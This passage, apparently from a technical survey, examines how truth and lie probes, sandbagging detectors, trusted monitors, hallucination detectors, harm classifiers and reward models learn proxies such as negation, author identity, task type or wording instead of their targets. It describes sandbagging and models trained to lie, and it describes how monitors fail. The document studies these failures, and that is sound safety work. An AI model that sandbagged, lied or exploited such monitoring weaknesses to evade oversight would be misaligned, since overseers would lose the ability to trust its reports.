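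When Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes on the science facts, the company statements and their negations, normalisation did not stop the probes from learning something other than truth. The loss fell to between 0.003 and 0.013, but accuracy was only 0.50 to 0.57. At two of the three layers, the average output was at least 0.97 for affirmative statements and below 0.04 for negated ones, although only about half of each group was true, so these probes had learned to detect negation. Normalisation equalises only the average and spread of each activation, and a probe with a hidden layer, like theirs, can use other differences between the groups. At the third layer, the probe reached a low loss in some other way, also unrelated to truth.

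The loss has the same weakness for features other than negation. For any yes-or-no feature of a pair, such as whether it mentions a city, a probe could output 1 for the affirmative statement and 0 for the negated one when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent. The outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss equally well. In their experiments, CCS and similar methods found whichever feature was prominent in the activations, even if it had nothing to do with the model's knowledge.

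CCS probes were often more than 80% accurate without any labels, and that result still needs an explanation. Burns and colleagues also found that CCS could do well with very few examples, which they took as a hint that truth is a salient feature. That may be right for the models and texts they used. But a developer cannot tell from a low loss alone whether the probe found truth or some other salient feature, and using labels to check would mean the method is no longer unsupervised.

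### Probes that handle negation

Later probes handled negation better, and their results also counted against a related suspicion, that truth probes merely measure how likely a text is. Language models usually assign a higher probability to true statements, so a probe that measured likelihood could appear to detect truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built sets of simple statements, including some in which the true statements tend to be less likely than the false ones. "The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia" is false, but it joins a city to its own country, so a language model may find it more likely than the true statement "The city of Krasnodar is not in South Africa". For LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between truth and log probability was −0.63 on the negated city statements and −0.89 on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. Probes trained on other sets often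 still separated true from false statements in these sets, which a probe that measured likelihood could not have done.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested likelihood in another way. They trained a probe of this kind for the model Llama 3.3 70B on true and false statements, both affirmative and negated. They then set up a quiz in which wrong answers earned a point and right answers earned nothing. After some 16 rounds the model expected a wrong answer with a probability of about 0.999. The probe still separated the right answers from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The quiz prompt also stated the correct answer to each question, so a probe could in principle have passed by comparing the reply with the prompt. Likelihood, however, would have produced an AUROC near 0.

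These results limit what we can conclude from the earlier failures. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that particular probes, trained on mostly affirmative sentences, had not found a representation of truth, but this does not show that a language model has none.

### A sandbagging detector and the identity of the model

*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance, such as giving wrong answers in a safety test so that evaluators underestimate a model's abilities. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues (2026) tried to detect it with probes trained on the embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text) of deceptive and honest texts. The detector found 89% of the sandbagging (95% confidence interval 82% to 94%) when the test mixed texts from different models, but 2% (0% to 8%) when the test compared texts from a single model.

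The likely proxy is which model wrote the answer. Suppose model A wrote most of the sandbagged answers in a collection and model B wrote most of the honest ones. A detector can then score well by recognising A's vocabulary, typical answer length or formatting. This is the same problem as with the contractors and the chat logs, except that here both sources are language models.

Lin and colleagues checked this explanation with an *honest-versus-honest control*, which measured how well probes could separate one model's honest texts from another's. None of the texts was deceptive, so a probe that could respond only to deception would do no better than chance. The probes were highly accurate. This shows that embeddings contain enough information to identify the author, but not that the detector used it. However, the detector also stopped working when the author was always the same, as one would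 expect if it had depended on the author.

The 2% recall depends on the threshold for flagging. If one model's texts all receive low scores, almost none will be flagged, even if the sandbagged ones score slightly higher than the rest. The detector was useless at that threshold, but its scores may still have contained a little information about sandbagging.

The same researchers found a related fault in *trusted monitoring*, in which a model that developers trust rates how suspicious another model's output is. Wrong answers tended to get higher suspicion ratings (the correlation between correctness and suspicion was −0.66). A monitor that rates errors as suspicious will flag a weak model even when that model is performing as well as it can.

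*Same Question, Different Lies* reports more success with *cross-context consistency*, which detected 67% of sandbagging with 5% false alarms. The method asks the same question in several ways. A model that lacks an ability should fail on the same things every time, while a model that is pretending has to decide each time where to fail, and its choices may not match. But inconsistency is also a proxy, and an honest model that is sensitive to wording would show it too.

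### Judges that scored identical replies

In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build lie detectors for several large language models. Many entries used a *judge*, a second and usually smaller language model that reads the conversation and decides whether the reply is a lie. The research group EleutherAI used a judge that answered the user's question before seeing the other model's reply, then assessed the claims in that reply. This detector had a mean AUROC of 0.926 on the competition's validation data.

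EleutherAI then tested whether a judge could detect lies without any evidence from the reply. The researchers asked the model Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions, five times each. They kept 60 questions that it always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. They attached the same reply to each of these questions, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply counted as a lie for the 60 questions that Gemma could answer and as honest for the other 60.

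Every reply was the same, so the judges could not have used the replies to tell the lies from the honest answers. Three judges from different model families still had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. With 60 conversations of each kind, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.05, so chance is unlikely to explain the scores as a group, though it may explain the differences between the judges.

The judges appear to have used their own knowledge as a proxy for Gemma's. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they can often answer the same questions. In the trivia set, when one of the two models compared did not know an answer, the other also did not know it about 96% of the time, compared with an overall rate of roughly 23%.

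Further tests support this explanation. When the researchers removed the reply and asked one judge, Qwen 3.5 9B, whether it knew the answer, its response predicted the label about as well as the full lie-detection task had. Whether Qwen could actually answer the question predicted the label even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. If each question counts as either answered or not, the AUROC equals ½ + (p − q)/2, where p is Qwen's success rate on the questions Gemma could answer and q is its success rate on those Gemma could not. Qwen's success rate was therefore about 64 percentage points higher on the questions Gemma could answer.

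When EleutherAI compared only questions whose answers were all known to the judge, or all unknown to it, the remaining separation was statistically indistinguishable from chance. The set was small enough that a weak additional signal could have been missed. The judges were also at chance when the model denied knowing something about itself, where they had no outside fact to draw on.

Such a judge can be useful, because a model that denies knowing an easy fact is often lying. But its verdict depends on the question and the judge. Developers can remove a fact from a model by further training or leave it out of the training data. The model would then be honest when it said "I don't know", but the judge would still know the answer and flag the reply. The judge is also likely to miss a lie when the model conceals knowledge that the judge lacks, which matters most when the judge is much weaker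 than the model.

### Hallucination scores that came from the task

Hallucination detectors resemble lie detectors, but they are meant to detect unsupported content whether or not the model represents it as false. *RAGTruth* (Niu et al., 2024) is a widely used collection for testing them. It contains responses that language models wrote from supplied source material when answering questions, summarising, or turning structured data into prose. People marked the words in each response that the source did not support.

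Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined ReDeEP, a leading detector. ReDeEP uses a language model's internal computations to estimate how much an answer draws on the source and how much on what the model learned in training. For answers by LLaMA-2 7B, its AUROC was 0.73 when question answering, summaries and data-to-text answers were pooled. Within each task it was lower, at 0.64 for question answering, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40, which is worse than chance, for data-to-text answers.

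The combined score can exceed all three because AUROC compares every hallucinated answer with every sound one, including answers from different tasks. Data-to-text answers contained hallucinations far more often than the others. A detector that gives data-to-text answers higher scores will therefore rank many of these pairs correctly, even if it can't detect hallucinations.

Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that uses only the task type, labelling every data-to-text answer as hallucinated and every other answer as sound. It had an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.733 and 0.746 for the two versions of ReDeEP on the same test and 0.704 for a probe of Azaria and Mitchell's design.

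The rule's score follows from the make-up of the test set. The published results imply 150 answers for each task, with hallucinations in 123 of the data-to-text answers, 52 of the question-answering ones and 51 of the summaries. So 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers came from data-to-text, or 54%, compared with 27 of the 224 sound ones, or 12%. By the formula for a yes-or-no feature,

AUROC = ½ + (0.54 − 0.12)/2 = 0.71

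The task was also easy to identify from the activations. Prompts for the data-to-text task contain JSON, a data format full of braces and quotation marks, and a linear probe trained to recognise this task had an AUROC of 1.0. Like the honest-versus-honest control, this result shows that detectors could have used the task as a proxy. Their much lower scores within each task are the evidence that they did.

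A plain linear probe scored 0.80 on the whole collection but only between 0.64 and 0.69 on the separate tasks, which is still above chance, so some signal remained within the tasks. Reporting results by task would have prevented the misreading. Niu and colleagues did this when they introduced the collection, but later papers pooled the tasks and produced the misleading figures.

Pooling can hide a similar difference between kinds of lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports held-out AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for a detector on two language models. Some of the deceptive replies followed an instruction to deceive, and others were spontaneous. The detector separated instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly but barely separated spontaneous ones, even when each was compared with a truthful reply to the same example. The detector may have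 responded to effects of the instruction. It may also be that some of the spontaneous lies were hardly lies. In one example about the safety of a donation shipment, the reply labelled deceptive disclosed a security breach in nearly the same words as the truthful one, and the detector's scores for the two replies differed by less than 0.01.

### Whether lie probes respond to things other than lies

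A lie detector should also not flag behavior that is unusual but honest. Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a standard deception probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful reply from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson under orders to protect the company's reputation. A probe trained on overt lies classified that reply correctly. The researchers suggest that the standard probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

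von Klinski and colleagues tested this possibility, among others, on eight earlier probes. They first had language models answer factual questions in 15 roles with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a citizen of the *Star Trek* universe. The same models also answered as ordinary assistants. Most of the probes separated the assistant's true answers from the characters' false ones, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But every false answer came with a role in the system prompt and every true answer came without one, so a probe could succeed by detecting the role. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same role prompt and ran the probes again.

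They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with one suspected proxy. The quiz described above tests *likelihood*. The *persona belief* test has the model play Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but allows it to disagree with her. The correct answer contradicts Nora's belief. The *compliance* test asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. Other examples require round brackets, so the shape of the bracket does not reveal which answer is correct.

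The table gives AUROCs for separating true answers from false ones. It covers five of the earlier probes and a new one by von Klinski and colleagues, all applied to Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same role prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
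| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Seven of the eight earlier probes scored below 0.5 on the compliance test. The eighth ranked true and false answers the wrong way round in two of the other four tests. When truth and compliance conflicted, compliance influenced the seven probes' scores more than truth did, which fits the Boeing example. The test does not rule out some influence from truth, because it never varies truth while holding compliance fixed. How strongly a probe should flag a model that is openly playing a character also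 depends on what counts as a lie.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how ordinary training data can produce this confusion. In the paper's game, a language model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the answer the game prescribes is always the true bit. A probe trained on ally conversations therefore gets the same labels whether it is meant to detect the truth or the prescribed answer, and testing it on held-out ally conversations cannot show which one it detects. With a rival, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe whose AUROC for the truth is a has an AUROC of 1 − a for the prescribed answer.

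In one experiment, reward training had taught the model Gemma-2-9B to lie to rivals every time. Probes trained on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in rival conversations. Jayabahu then trained new probes on both kinds of conversation, labelled with the true bit, and they scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations. The truth could still be read from the activations, so the low score did not show that the model had learned to hide it. The new probes also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the truth from the model's answers may not account for the whole improvement. And since the prompt states the bit, the probes may simply have read a copy of it. Even so, the result is a reason for caution in interpreting below-chance scores, including those that EleutherAI found when it applied its own probes to unfamiliar kinds of deception.

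Another of Jayabahu's experiments closely resembles the example of two detectors with equal held-out scores in the discussion of underspecification. Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to lie to rivals, using 15 versions of the instruction. Jayabahu trained one probe on conversations under a reference version and kept it fixed, and trained a fresh probe for each of the other versions. For one of those versions, both probes were 100% accurate on held-out ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations the fixed probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the fresh one 0.080.

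The remedy in both papers is to train on examples in which truth and the proxy disagree. For their new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added questions such as "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?" under an instruction always to answer "No". They included both answers and labelled them only by correctness, so the obedient and much more likely answer was labelled false. They chose this data to separate truth from compliance and likelihood, so perfect scores on those two tests are unsurprising. The score of 0.976 under the same role prompt is better evidence because the training data contained no characters with false beliefs, although compliance and likelihood also conflict with truth in that test.

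On a different model, Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on the question "Did you lie?" passed all three proxy tests, with nearly perfect scores for likelihood, persona belief and compliance. But under the same role prompt, its AUROC was 0.171. Something other than the three suspected proxies must have reversed its ranking, and von Klinski and colleagues have not identified it.

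## Harm classifiers that had learned wording and format

Classifiers of harmful text had this fault before anyone built lie probes. In 2018, Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, studied a classifier trained to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. It gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so a comment containing it was six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. The mistake would hardly have shown up in held-out accuracy, which would have dropped by only half a percentage point even if the classifier had misjudged every comment containing the word.

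Dixon and colleagues exposed the problem by swapping identity terms in template sentences. They reduced it by adding harmless text containing the over-represented terms to the training data, and the classifier's overall performance stayed about the same.

HateCheck, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, is a set of 3,728 short test cases for hate speech classifiers. The cases are divided into 29 groups, each testing one ability. Eighteen groups contain different kinds of hateful statement. The other eleven contain harmless statements that resemble hate, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. The classifiers Röttger and colleagues tested, two of them commercial products, often flagged those replies. Because HateCheck gives a separate result for each group, a developer can see which kind of statement causes the errors.

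### Probes that scored above 98%

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes meant to detect harmful requests from a language model's activations. They gathered seven public sets of harmful requests and four of harmless ones. For each test, they combined one harmful set with one harmless set, held out 20% of the requests, and trained a probe on the rest. The probe read the model's last-layer activations at the last token of the request. They repeated this for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters.

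Held-out accuracy was above 98% in every combination. But each label came from its own source, like the contractors' requests and the chat logs in the full-stop example, so a probe could have succeeded by recognising the source. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, were already 94% to 98% accurate, which suggests that the sources were easy to tell apart.

### What a word-count baseline shows

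Wang and colleagues next trained a classifier that had no access to activations. Naive Bayes counts how often each word occurs in the harmful and the harmless training requests, then adds up the evidence from the words in a new one:

score = log [P(harmful) / P(harmless)] + Σ log [P(word | harmful) / P(word | harmless)]

A word that is four times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones adds log 4 to the score, wherever it appears in the sentence. Other versions counted pairs or triples of adjacent words. Accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was above 95% in most combinations.

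So a detector can pass this held-out test using almost no information about what a request means. But, as with the honest-versus-honest control, this shows only that a proxy is available, not that the probes used it. Comparing the two scores can narrow the possibilities a little. If a baseline gets 96% of a test right and a probe gets 99%, the probe must be right on at least three-quarters of the examples the baseline gets wrong, so it uses information the baseline lacks, which could be about harmfulness or sentence structure.

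A classifier based on word frequencies is easy to train and often scores well on harm datasets. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), one had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak data (a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards). It scored only 0.83 on sentiment, where individual words can mislead ("not bad" is praise), while a method based on activations reached 0.97. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) reports that the words alone predict the label in many public safety datasets. On several public sets, a probe trained on only 32 examples came close to its best possible score.

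Text-only baselines can also use features other than words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares its probes with four text-only baselines, which use single words, word pairs, short character strings, and prompt length.

An available proxy may explain less than it seems to. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. A second classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as many features, few of which are active at once. Between 28% and 44% of the features with the most influence on the verdict depended on particular datasets, meaning that their weights shrank sharply or changed sign when one dataset was missing from the training data. According to David and Fomin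 (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, Fomin's experiments showed that these features did not cause the drop in performance on new datasets, even though the results look like shortcut learning.

Wu and Wei responded by building a dataset in which counting words does not help distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one that shares as many of its words as possible. For example, a request for a printer that can produce passable twenty-pound notes is paired with a request for one that can produce passable stage money. When a word kept appearing only in harmful requests or only in harmless ones, they used it in the other kind in later pairs.

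### Near-zero accuracy on other harmful sets

Third, Wang and colleagues tested the probes on data from new sources. They trained each probe on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, and one of two harmful sets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested the probes on Dolly, which is harmless, and on HarmBench and AdvBench, which are harmful. The table shows the accuracy of four of the 14 probes. The probe in the last row has the highest accuracy on both new harmful sets.

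| Language model | Harmful training set | Held-out | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.2% | 81.4% | 10.5% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |

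These low figures depend on the threshold. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so accuracy on it is the share of requests that score above the threshold. If every score drops by the same amount on new data, that share can fall to zero even though harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones.

The two measures can differ widely. In Fomin's work, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B that had seen no HarmBench data in training flagged 43% of the HarmBench requests. David and Fomin tested a similar probe, on the same model and layer, and found that a random HarmBench request scored above a random harmless prompt about 81% of the time. When they followed each user message with an instruction to classify the input and read the activations there, the figure rose to 91%. On average, an instruction that named two meaningless classes, A and B, helped about as much as one that named "malicious" and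 "benign". David and Fomin therefore do not claim that their probe reads harmfulness.

The threshold cannot fully explain Wang and colleagues' results, though, because the probes were also tested on Dolly's harmless prompts at the same threshold. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. The Gemma 3 27B probe in the table flagged 10.2% of Dolly and nothing in HarmBench. A tenth of the harmless prompts therefore scored higher than every harmful one, so any threshold low enough to catch a HarmBench prompt would also flag that tenth. This limits the AUROC for this pair of datasets to at most 0.90. It may be much lower, but the exact value can't be calculated from the published numbers.

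The size of the drop also depends on the training data. Each of these probes was trained on a single dataset. Fomin trained probes on many datasets at once, leaving out a different one each time, and found a smaller drop. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC fell from 0.997 on held-out examples from the training datasets to 0.912 on the datasets left out. This is still a serious loss, because it means a harmless prompt outranks a harmful one in 88 out of 1,000 pairs instead of 3.

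A drop like this shows that the probe relied on something that did not carry over, but not what that was. HarmBench may differ from ForbiddenQuestions in how it phrases requests, in the kinds of harm it covers, or in both.

### Harmless requests in a harmful form

To separate wording from content, Wang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o replace the dangerous parts of the harmful requests with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length the same. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Every edited request was harmless, but across three language models, two harmless training sets and four harmful ones, the probes classified only 8% to 37% of the edited requests as harmless.

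This is the most informative step in the paper, because the probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the requests after the edits removed the harm, compared with about 99% of the originals. A probe that responded only to words like "bomb", which the edits removed, would not have flagged the edited requests. The probes must have responded to something that remained, such as the form of the sentence or the more ordinary words around the removed ones.

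One reason to treat the exact percentages with caution is the quality of the edits. GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that sound or look like the original word, and one example in its instructions turned "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Some of the edited requests are therefore probably strange, and the probes' training data contained nothing similar labelled as harmless. Wang and colleagues do not report having people check the edits.

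The second is that the probes had probably trained on the originals of many edited requests. MaliciousInstruct, one of the harmful sets, has 100 requests. The accuracies on its edited version include 11%, 17% and 37%, which are impossible in a test on only the 20 requests held out from training. If the test covered the whole set, most of the edited requests were near-copies of training examples labelled "harmful", and a probe that had partly memorised those examples would flag the copies too. Accuracy might have been somewhat higher on new requests in the same style.

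Next, GPT-4o paraphrased the edited AdvBench and HarmBench requests, which were already harmless. The probes classified 83% to 100% of the paraphrases as harmless, compared with 21% to 37% of the requests before paraphrasing. Since the paraphrases were meant to keep the same meaning, the wording must have made the difference.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned "instructional patterns", the typical phrasing of harmful requests. That is plausible, but at least two other explanations fit. First, the tests on new datasets had shown that probes of this kind classify most unfamiliar text as harmless, including harmful text. Any thorough rewriting might therefore have had the same effect, whether or not it removed a particular pattern. Second, the paraphrases may have resembled the harmless training data, which in this comparison was Alpaca. An earlier OpenAI model wrote most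 of Alpaca's instructions, and GPT-4o's style may be closer to theirs than to that of the harmful sets.

Wang and colleagues tested harmful requests in their original wording and harmless requests in both wordings, but not harmful requests in new wording. If the probes had flagged most of those, they would have been responding to harm as well as to phrasing. The evidence that they relied on phrasing would be much stronger if they had flagged few.

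Changing the type of classifier made little difference. On Gemma 3 4B, logistic regression and a small neural network matched the original probe's 99% accuracy on held-out requests but scored about 23% to 30% on the edited ones.

The language models themselves seem to have the information that the probes failed to use, but the evidence comes only from the original datasets, in which a request's source still reveals its label. When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether a request was harmful, the models were right on at least 96.5% of AdvBench and HarmBench and at least 99.8% of Alpaca and Dolly. The paper does not report how the models judged the edited requests, which would show whether they do better than the probes.

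### Safe questions with alarming words

The last step uses XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that Röttger and colleagues released in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts that contain alarming language, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Wang and colleagues report that their probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts. They give only this range, without a breakdown by model.

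By comparison, the probes flagged between 5% and 21% of the Dolly prompts, so they were not simply flagging everything unfamiliar. The alarming words in XSTest's safe prompts are an obvious explanation for the difference. But those prompts are also short, direct questions, as many harmful requests are, so sentence form may account for part of it. Results on XSTest's unsafe prompts would have helped, because a probe that flags 60% of the safe prompts has learned something about harm if it flags all of the unsafe ones, but not if it flags only 60% of them.

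As recently as October 2026, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* used XSTest to measure how often guard models, which are language models trained to classify harmful text, flag harmless prompts.

### Harm detectors in use

Developers now include such difficult harmless examples in their own tests, and these examples still cause far more false alarms than ordinary traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The harmless test prompts include ordinary coding requests and "hard negatives", which are legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a famous data breach happened. The table gives error rates for two probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and for the same model instructed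 to classify the prompt.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts flagged | Hard negatives flagged | Short attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05% | 11.41% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Probe selected for further experiments | 0.7% | 6.71% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

All three detectors flagged hard negatives at least nine times as often as ordinary prompts. For the probes, this difference is partly deliberate. The researchers set each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counted 25 times as much as one on a hard negative. Some of the difference also reflects real difficulty, because a legitimate security question and an attack may differ only in the user's purpose.

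The last column shows the effect of longer prompts. The researchers trained both probes on short prompts, while the long-context prompts were mostly computer code and ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The linear probe averages its score over all the tokens, so one harmful passage barely affects the result. Another probe, which took the highest score instead of the average, missed none of the long-context attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The selected probe averages over short stretches of text and takes the highest of those averages, which keeps both missed attacks and false alarms low.

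Anthropic has published a much lower figure, but it counts all flags, correct or not. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines a probe with a separate classifier to detect requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for a system Anthropic had described earlier. The rate of false alarms across all traffic can therefore hardly be higher than 0.05%, but it can be much higher among particular users. If biology questions made up 1% of the traffic and received all the flags, the system would be flagging 5% of them. The paper also reports, without giving figures, that the probe by itself flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

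A detector may raise many false alarms because its developers chose a broad rule, not because it learned the wrong feature. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this was intentional, because the company could not yet separate dangerous requests from harmless ones reliably enough. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules to permit more harmless uses and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests passed to the other model by about 85%. The first classifier treated topic as a stand-in for harm by design, but an outside tester using harmless biology questions would have seen much the same results from a classifier that had learned to do so by accident.

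Whether a blocked request counts as an error depends on what the developer wanted the classifier to block. Anthropic's published list for cybersecurity includes debugging and secure coding among the benign uses that the classifier should not block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new version, trained to block one more kind of request, also flags routine coding and debugging more often. By the list's standard, this change made the classifier worse at recognising harmless requests. The company accepts some of these errors as a "safety margin", meaning that it sets the classifier to block requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones.

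*TRACE* (2026) compared 18 publicly available guard models on users' prompts and on language models' reasoning and answers. Google's ShieldGemma models and Meta's LlamaGuard-2 wrongly flagged safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content, while other models missed a lot of unsafe content.

Even a probe that works well can start flagging many more harmless prompts when the developer updates the language model it reads. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the thresholds of harm probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model without changing the probes or thresholds. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by at most 0.006 in all 18, so a developer who monitored only AUROC would have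 missed the increase. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase. But resetting the threshold doesn't change how a probe ranks requests, so a probe that ranked them by their wording before the update will still do so afterwards.

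## Reward models that pick the right answer for the wrong reason

Reward models can rely on format too, and may score well on a standard test by doing so. RewardBench, a widely used test from 2024, measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers to a prompt higher. In every mathematics item, the correct answer shows its final result in a box, while the wrong answer gives it under the heading "# Answer". A reward model that always chose the answer with the box would score 100% on these items.

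### Changing the format but not the answer

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) rewrites RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Nine use templates, such as putting quotation marks around the text or adding a random web address. Ten imitate everyday noise, including typing errors, paraphrases, and translation into Spanish and back. The other nine target mathematics, Python code or safety. Quotation marks might justify a slightly lower score, but they should affect both answers equally, so Wu and colleagues checked for changes in the ranking rather than in the scores.

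They tested ten reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. For mathematics, they swapped the two formats so that the wrong answer had the box. For Python, they added the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the wrong one, which doesn't change how either program runs. In a milder version, they added "# bad" to both. The table shows accuracy for five of the ten models.

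| Reward model | Maths | Maths, formats swapped | Python | Python, misleading comments | Python, "# bad" on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 73% | 93% | 22% | 93% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 91% | 71% | 80% | 39% | 60% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 93% | 80% | 96% | 10% | 90% |
| InternLM2-20B | 94% | 95% | 96% | 56% | 94% |
| Self-taught evaluator 70B | 84% | 79% | 98% | 63% | 94% |

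The fall from just over 95% to 73% on mathematics was the largest among the ten reward models. Changes for the other nine ranged from a one-point rise to a 19-point drop.

Even the worst-affected model did not judge by format alone, since the swap would then have cut its accuracy from 100% to 0%. If it was right on 95% of the items before the swap and 73% after, it must have been right both times on at least 68%, and the format did not decide those. The swap turned a right verdict into a wrong one on 22% to 27% of the items. The same box was available to InternLM2-20B but apparently had little effect on its verdicts.

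The comments had a much larger effect. An accuracy of 10% is far below chance, so something pushed the verdicts toward the wrong answer. Adding "# bad" to both programs lowered no reward model's accuracy by more than 20 points, so most of the drop came from the contrast between the two comments.

These changes also altered the ranking of the reward models by accuracy. Among the seven of the ten models that give each answer a numerical score, the most accurate on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

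### Training for consistency

Wu and colleagues then tried to train a reward model that cared less about wording. Their training data gave each answer y to a prompt x a score s based on human ratings. They had a language model paraphrase the answer as ỹ, then trained the reward model, RM, to minimise the average of

(RM(x, y) − s)² + α(RM(x, y) − RM(x, ỹ))²

The first term penalises a score that differs from the human one. The second, weighted by α = 10, penalises a difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase. The table compares the resulting reward model with one trained in the ordinary way. "Transformed" means the average over the transformations that apply to those items.

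| Items | Ordinary training: original | Ordinary training: transformed | Consistency training: original | Consistency training: transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Consistency training lowered accuracy on the original items by 1.7 to 5.7 points. It raised accuracy on the transformed items by 3 to 4 points, except on safety, where accuracy fell by about two. On difficult chat, the drop in accuracy from original to transformed items shrank from 16.6 points to 8.7, but about half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original items.

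It also helped with changes very different from paraphrases. On difficult chat, the average drop for the other transformations fell from 17.1 points to 8.9, while the drop for paraphrases barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4. The drop for paraphrases may have persisted because they did not always preserve what made one answer better. If so, some of the changed verdicts were not mistakes. Wu and colleagues checked the paraphrases by hand only on a small scale.

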